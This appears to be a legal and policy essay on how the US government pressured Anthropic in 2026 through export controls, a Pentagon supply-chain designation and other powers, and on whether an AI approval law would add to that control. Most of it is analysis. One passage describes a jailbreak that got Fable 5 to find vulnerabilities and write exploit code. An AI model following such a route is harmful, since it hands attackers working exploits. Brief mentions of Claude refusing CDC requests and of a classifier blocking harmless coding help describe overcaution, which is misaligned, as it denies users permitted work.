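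David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the same events differently. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate if the request came with the 90-minute deadline.

At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to send either model to any country or to share it with any "foreign person" anywhere, or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for every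 customer, including Americans.

The department then relaxed the restrictions in two steps.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public | A small group of partners | No licence needed |
| 12 to 26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Licence needed for both models |
| 26 to 30 June | Off for all customers | More than 100 approved US institutions | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
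| From 1 July | Open to the public | Approved US organizations, with more under discussion | No licence needed |

The partial exemption of 26 June came in a second letter, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A member of the cabinet was thus announcing government approval of a model four weeks after the president's order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

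### How an export rule reached Anthropic's own staff

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter to notify it privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before introducing a broader public rule.

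The letters also need less agreement within the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and didn't have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, so they would have had a say if Anthropic had applied for a licence, but none of them had to approve the decision to require one.

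The letter affected Anthropic's staff because of the rule on "deemed exports". When someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled designs to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as sending them to France. Foreign persons generally include people on work visas, but not US citizens or permanent residents. The licence requirement therefore covered Anthropic researchers on work visas, even for a model they might have helped to build.

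The same rule applied to Anthropic's customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned American businesses to check whether foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, for example through a coding tool that automatically sent requests to Anthropic.

The part of the order that applied inside Anthropic had a stronger legal basis than the part that applied to customers. Rozenshtein points out that export law fits a model's weights best. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy. Customers never receive them, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers, but some employees work with the weights directly. A narrower order that covered only the weights would have left Fable 5 on sale while restricting which of Anthropic's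 researchers could work on it, and few people outside the company would have noticed.

Rozenshtein thinks such a restriction could be self-defeating, because it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it could also make it hard for American AI companies to hire from abroad. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that on a broad reading of the letter, a company might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI infrastructure. On a narrower reading, the department was concerned only about the hacking abilities of these two models.

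This is far from a full approval power, because Anthropic's American staff could still train models, test them and use them for research without asking for permission. The harm to the company would depend on how many of its important researchers were foreign and how easily others could take over their work. After two weeks, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement. But if weights are controlled technology, officials could send the same kind of letter about a model that a company had never released.

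### Two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

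Mayer Brown called both uses novel, partly because the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. Export regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick didn't identify one. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, which contradicted the bureau's earlier advice. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign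 that the department lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about an existing power.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds an argument from how the regulations treat ordinary software. Showing source code, the version programmers write and read, to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export. Object code, the version a computer runs, is exempt, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees even less, only its answers.

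The government could make two serious replies. The first is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this, so it would struggle to argue that access gives nothing away. The second, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers might be controlled technology, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. That theory supports controls on dangerous answers much better than a ban on all foreign users, which also blocks harmless uses such as help with a spreadsheet.

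The regulation on military intelligence raised a different problem, because it concerns only certain countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The best defence of such a broad order comes from an argument made by one of its critics, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. It argued that the order was unenforceable because users don't state their nationality when they register and can easily disguise their location. But if Anthropic can't tell a Canadian customer from a Chinese intelligence officer, an order limited to China and Russia would not have worked either.

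On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology, what criteria would determine when the order ended, and who would make that decision. Kessler's testimony suggests that the department skipped at least the interagency part of that process.

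Despite these doubts, the order may still have been legal. Three days after it was issued, Rozenshtein wrote that its legal basis was plausible on its face, and no court ever ruled on it.

### What evidence did the government have?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company also said that US and British government testers, among others, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

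Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), made the jailbreak look slightly more serious. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic ran the same tests on them. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests for help with code.

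Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the results. The public learned of the government's case mainly through statements by current and former officials. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Kessler said that the order followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks, not from a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's statements are compatible if the centre did its tests after the order, or if officials thought that even strong safeguards left too much risk in a model this good at hacking. Otherwise, it is unclear which evaluation Kessler meant.

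The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Semafor reported a similar concern about partners with close ties to China. Concern about Chinese access would fit the regulation on military intelligence much better than the jailbreak does, though a new classifier would have done little to address it.

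### An emergency measure or arbitrary licensing?

The main defence of the order is that a government can't take back a dangerous capability once it has spread. Hoefer distinguishes two tests: officials could ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if similar models are available elsewhere. Anthropic assumes the first test in its objections. Hoefer thinks the second is easier to defend than its critics admit, because by the time anyone has proved that a capability is new, it may be too late to contain it.

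This is a decent argument for stopping a release for a few days while experts examine it, but a weaker one for an open-ended licence requirement on one company when, at least by that company's tests, its competitors were selling models that could do the same thing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, told the government that the ban took the best tools away from the people who defend computer systems.

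R Street considered the order exactly the kind of mandatory approval regime that the president had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework. It also suspected that the order was politically motivated. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in the spring the White House had objected to wider access to an earlier Mythos model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

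By the end of June, Anthropic was no longer the only company affected, because OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A personal vendetta against Anthropic is therefore a less complete explanation. The precedent is also more worrying for anyone concerned about licensing, because OpenAI accepted a similar restriction two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

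Many critics of the order concluded that Congress should write a proper law. Rozenshtein wanted one with meaningful standards and a defined process, and Anthropic's statement supported letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute made the process fair and transparent. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, in the newsletter Out of Control, also called for a statute but opposed formal licensing, and warned that the episode could make licensing look like a reasonable compromise.

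Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that release is the wrong time for the main safety check, because companies are then in a hurry to sell. She proposed that a technically capable agency assess the most capable models inside each company every few months. These assessments would have let officials examine Mythos 5 well before customers depended on it.

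A new statute would not necessarily replace the government's existing power to apply export controls to AI models. Unless Congress also limited that power, officials who found the statutory process too slow could still require a licence by letter.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A customer challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that the order violated a legal protection for exchanging information with foreigners.

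The department withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case once its access returned. One of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI systems "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to the law firm's page *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. That question remains open, and a short order is hard to test in court, especially in a field where Congress has already limited judicial review. There is no sign, however, that the government withdrew the order to avoid a judgment.

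### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick's final letter linked the end of the restrictions to three commitments by Anthropic, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

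Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It would give the government expanded early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would promptly report significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them. It would also provide staff and significant computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years and presented some of these commitments as a continuation of that work, so it is unclear how much it conceded because of the order.

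Most of these commitments concern security. They don't give officials a say over which models Anthropic trains or which research it pursues. The closest they come is a promise to set up teams for "shared government priorities", whose importance depends on the size of the teams and who sets the priorities. Eighteen days is also too short to show much about the effect on research, which companies plan over months or years. A company worried about another letter might quietly avoid research that officials disliked, and this would become visible only much later, if at all.

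The government had much more direct influence over which customers could use the model. In the last days of June it kept a list of the organizations that could use Mythos 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After the order ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have the model. The arrangements that followed the temporary restriction applied to future models and had no announced end date.

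Anthropic also negotiated from a weak position. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, so an indefinite ban on its newest products was especially damaging. Lutnick had set no deadline for a decision and published no criteria for lifting the ban. In the bargaining model of the previous section, a company concedes the most under these conditions. The episode is therefore better evidence of what officials can obtain through an improvised power than of what they could obtain under a statute with deadlines and a closed list of grounds.

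## Can a government take control of an AI company without an approval power?

The US government already has several ways to put pressure on an AI company, and in 2026 it used or threatened most of them. Officials issued the June export order, tried to shut Anthropic out of military business, threatened to compel the company to provide its services, and asked companies to hold back new models. If these powers already let a government control an AI company, a law requiring approval for internal work would add little danger. But these powers differ a lot in how far they reach into a company's research.

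### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The simplest way for a government to influence an AI company is to choose what it buys. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive hacking, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

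In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't deal with the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. Officials objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. In practice Anthropic had no such veto. It couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a use it disliked, and could only point to the contract.

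On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. On Friday afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies phased the technology out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

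Hegseth's ban could have hurt Anthropic much more than losing its federal contracts. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military and also supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Read literally, the ban would have stopped them from supplying Anthropic, which would then have struggled to train new models.

The harm was smaller in practice. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. In its lawsuit, Anthropic forecast that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, before anyone could test these forecasts.

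Officials didn't consistently treat Anthropic as dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Michael had called the company a hostile party in his memo justifying the designation. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

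### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which sent the company to two courts. They reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
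| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| The court's view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also noted that the government's account of the danger kept changing. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the Pentagon was running them, the government argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update. Lin found no law that allowed Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

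The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

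In September, Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas held that the second law doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

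The majority relied partly on two incidents that Lin had found unconvincing. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, Anthropic supposedly objected to a military operation. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive had made a comment to another contractor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

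The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the procedures the law requires before a designation, but called this a harmless error, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of such procedures, because a company that can respond only after the minister has publicly declared his decision final is unlikely to change his mind.

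The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael told CNBC in November that most companies in the military's supply chain develop weapons, so a model they can't use for weapons is a risk to that supply chain. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but they don't justify stopping a contractor's accountants from using Claude to prepare invoices for a civilian customer, as Hegseth's original ban would have done.

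The September ruling matters for every AI company because they all train their models and can deliver updates. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. If distrust is enough, officials could make the same finding about any AI company they have a dispute with. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

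Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties supported the request, warning that companies would stop setting safety limits if any limit the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects this one to do so because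 it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, but it has not got the terms it wanted from Anthropic. Michael said in November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for the activities Anthropic restricted. Around the time of the February deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon, so the military could get much of what it wanted from another company. Such competition gives officials less need to coerce any one company, but it also means a company loses more by refusing, because the business goes to a rival.

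Anthropic was able to refuse because most of its customers had no connection to the military and because a court acted within a month. A company that depended on defence contracts might have given in. Even so, the Pentagon was bargaining only over how it could use a finished product, not over which models Anthropic trained or what research it did.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

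Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure factories produced what the military needed. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The president can also direct the distribution of scarce materials and collect information from industry. President Biden relied on the power to collect information when he required companies in 2023 to report large training runs.

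If the Pentagon wanted more of a service that Anthropic already sold, it could probably use the act to require the company to serve it first. It would be harder to use the act to demand Claude without the two restrictions. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and a court might have to decide whether a ban on autonomous weapons is such a term. The Commerce Department can also set these exceptions aside.

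An order for a specially retrained model would fall under another exception, for products that the company doesn't supply. The rules also make an exception for things a company makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years, which describes an unreleased model fairly well. The act is therefore weakest for unreleased models, where supporters of an approval power most want the government to act.

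The Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce things, while an approval power would let the government stop them. But a large enough priority order could delay research indirectly. AI companies have limited computing power, and a company that had to devote much of it to the military might have to postpone its next training run. Officials could also delay a company's research by directing scarce chips to other companies, although the act sets stricter conditions for controlling civilian markets.

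Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has ruled on any of this. As Lin pointed out, the threat also contradicted his other one, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

### Requests, promises and a new office

Officials can also make requests, which carry more weight when the company is in a legal dispute with the government. When the White House objected in the spring to wider access to Mythos, no statute required Anthropic to seek permission. But the company was then fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and the government could still decide whether to settle, appeal or look for another legal tool.

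The Constitution limits such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York official could not coerce insurers into cutting ties with the association to suppress its speech. Lin relied on that case in her ruling for Anthropic. The precedent helps a company that officials are punishing for its opinions, but it would probably do little for one that quietly agrees to delay a release on security grounds.

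The White House accord of 29 September is more public but has no more legal force. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). If a company ignored its auditor, the government couldn't sue to enforce the accord. It could respond through contracts, export controls or public criticism, as it could before the accord.

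On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). A president can create such an office and tell agencies to work with it, but he can't give it powers over private companies that Congress hasn't granted. Clayton can ask a company to stop a training run, but he would need an agency with a relevant legal power to compel it to stop.

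His appointment still matters because one official can coordinate the powers of many agencies. It also puts the companies' main contact in charge of the intelligence community, which includes agencies that use frontier models and have their own interest in who else gets them.

### Buying a share of the company

The Trump administration has also taken stakes in companies it considers strategically important. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants into shares. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained less formal control than a stake of that size might normally give.

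US Steel is almost the opposite case. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share". The share has no significant financial value, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the start of large training runs or the transfer of model weights. This would give it an approval power by contract, without any new law on AI.

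The government couldn't simply award itself such a share. Nippon Steel conceded it because it needed approval for a foreign takeover, and an AI company would need a comparably strong reason to do the same. Buying an ordinary stake would be expensive. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, 10 percent would cost about $150 billion, about 17 times what the government paid for its stake in Intel.

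Reports in 2026 described discussions about a government stake in OpenAI, but nothing was settled. The effect of a deal would depend mostly on its terms. Non-voting shares would give taxpayers part of the profits but give officials little say over research. The shares would also give the government a financial interest in a company it is supposed to regulate, and perhaps a reason to be harder on that company's competitors.

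### Seizure

The most important American case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' executives kept running the mills, but on the government's behalf. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the power to seize the mills. Five years earlier, Congress had considered allowing such seizures and decided against it.

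In an especially influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A president who seized an AI laboratory today without authority from Congress would be in a weak legal position.

*Youngstown* doesn't protect companies from every presidential order. Anthropic invoked it against Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument, though Anthropic won on most others, because the company hadn't shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The government is generally freer to stop buying a company's products than to take over the company.

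A 1948 law on military conscription also still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, if the government pays fair compensation. Truman's lawyers conceded that the law's conditions weren't met in 1952. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and it is uncertain whether a data centre would count as a plant or a model as a military article. Even so, a president seeking a legal basis for seizure would probably find the law more useful than a general claim of emergency.

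Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, which usually means the market value. A temporary seizure would also require compensation. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Supreme Court held that the owner deserved compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of its building and machines. Buying all of Anthropic would cost about a fifth of annual federal spending. But the government can pay after the seizure, so the cost might not deter a president who believed he faced an emergency.

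The government also can't seize the staff, who are free to resign. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Steel mills keep most of their value if the managers leave. If an AI company's staff left, the government could keep using the current models, because it would still have the weights and data centres, but it might struggle to build better ones. Foreign researchers could have particular trouble getting security clearances.

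This protection could weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because a government that seized them would need fewer of the people who built them. Some employees might also stay because they felt patriotic or because officials had persuaded them that the emergency was real.

### Should governments own AI companies?

Some people think government ownership or direction would be good. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a private company could not be trusted to protect superintelligent AI from foreign spies or to control a technology of such military importance. He expected the US government to lead a national project by 2027 or 2028, though he thought it would work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with its contractors, without formally nationalizing them.

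Another argument is that competition makes companies careless. A single public project could delay a training run to fix a safety problem without the risk that an American rival would overtake it. The public would also receive the profits, and voters could remove the people in charge.

These arguments are weaker than they appear. A national project would still race against China, perhaps more urgently because of its military role. Taxes could give the public a share of the profits without changing who owns the companies. Governments can also help companies with security without taking ownership of them, and secret government projects have had serious leaks too. Several Soviet spies worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

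Democratic accountability is the best argument for public ownership, but secrecy would undermine that accountability. Most members of Congress knew little or nothing about the Manhattan Project, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. The executive branch would in practice own a national AI project. It would have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. No private company would be left to refuse its orders.

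Nationalization would also make the government both developer and regulator. An agency that had staked its reputation on a project would have a strong reason to play down evidence that the project was dangerous. Cheng and Katzke's point about lost competition applies here too. Nationalization would be easier to defend if companies could no longer keep their models secure and no narrower measure had worked, but nothing that happened in 2026 came close to proving this.

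### What would an approval power add?

| Existing route | How far it reaches into internal research | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal to buy | No direct reach | Private customers |
| Supply chain designation | No direct reach, unless it cuts off suppliers of computing power | Statutes, and courts that disagree about them |
| Defense Production Act | Could delay research by claiming computing power or chips | Compels production and is untested on AI models |
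| Export controls | Can restrict foreign employees' access to model weights | Uncertain legal authority |
| Informal requests | As far as the company agrees | The company can refuse |
| Government shareholding | Depends on the terms | Usually needs the company's consent |
| Seizure | Complete, if enough staff stay | Lack of clear authority, compensation and resignations |

A government determined to control an AI company could do a lot with these powers, especially in combination. It might designate the company a supply chain risk, restrict its foreign staff and then offer relief in exchange for a golden share. The company might eventually win in court, but it could agree to a deal long before then. On this view, an approval law would add little to the danger, and might even reduce it if Congress replaced some of the improvised powers with a narrower one.

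But none of the existing powers gives officials a routine say over a company's research. They are mostly suited to confrontations, which tend to attract lawsuits and press coverage, and using some of them means spending money or losing useful technology. An approval power would routinely involve officials in each new project. It would also be cheap to use. The government must pay for a company it seizes, but it usually owes nothing when it refuses a permit, because courts treat regulation as a taking of property only in fairly extreme cases.

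Jackson's reasoning in *Youngstown* also suggests that an approval law would strengthen the president's legal position. A president who ordered a company to stop an experiment today would have to find legal authority for the order. Under an approval law, Congress would already have granted that authority, and the company would have to show that officials had misused it. If the law also listed demands that officials could not make, a president who made one anyway would be acting against the will of Congress, where his power is weakest.

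How much an approval power would add therefore depends on what a government wants. Officials already have strong tools to punish a company or influence its choice of customers. They have only indirect and unreliable ways to decide which research it may do, and an approval power would give them much of the control they lack. They could also use that control to punish or influence the company. In February Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms, accept the loss of federal business and continue training its next model. If the administration had also controlled the permit for that training run, Anthropic could have lost the model as well by refusing.

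## Did earlier approval regimes lead to state control?

None of the three American approval regimes described below ended with the government owning the companies it licensed. In atomic energy, the government started as the owner and used licences to let private companies in. But officials used export licences to influence how software companies designed their products, and broadcast licences to pressure news and comedy programmes. In China, one kind of licence has come with a state shareholding. The history therefore gives more reason to worry about state control than about nationalization.

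The four cases help show how particular rules worked in practice, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often approval powers lead to control. Regulators also license aircraft and medicines, usually without being accused of trying to run the manufacturers, so a list that favours political disputes makes licensing look more dangerous than it is.

### Atomic energy began as a monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, including plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. A company could in theory get a licence to use atomic energy, but the commission first had to report to Congress on the proposed use and wait 90 days, and it could revoke the licence at any time. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000), an official history, calls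 this a virtual government monopoly.

Even under this act, research did not require a licence. The commission had to distribute enough material for widespread independent work. But any laboratory that needed the material depended on the commission, which could inspect the work and take the material back from anyone who did not use it as their application described. A government that controls a scarce input can influence research without licensing it, and advanced chips could play the same role in AI.

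Congress ended the monopoly with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let companies own and run reactors under licences lasting up to 40 years. The commission could refuse a licence if, in its opinion, granting it would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. Anyone whose interests a licensing decision might affect could demand a hearing, and courts could review the final order. The commission could require technical information from commercial licensees, but could use it only for defence, security and safety. That rule addresses the worry that inspectors might pass a company's methods to a competitor, although a company might struggle to prove that an official had broken it.

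The 1954 act loosened the monopoly without reducing regulation everywhere. It required licences for research reactors too, but told the commission to regulate them as little as its duties allowed. The government kept ownership of nuclear fuel for another ten years.

The act also let the commission order the operation of any licensed plant if Congress declared a war or national emergency. After revoking a licence, the commission could take possession of the plant and run it if the public or the government's own production programme needed it. In extremely important cases it could enter before completing the usual procedures. The owner would get compensation. The government isn't known to have taken over a commercial power station this way, so the clauses show that a licensing law can make seizure legally easier, but not that it makes seizure likely. An AI licensing bill could leave such clauses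 out.

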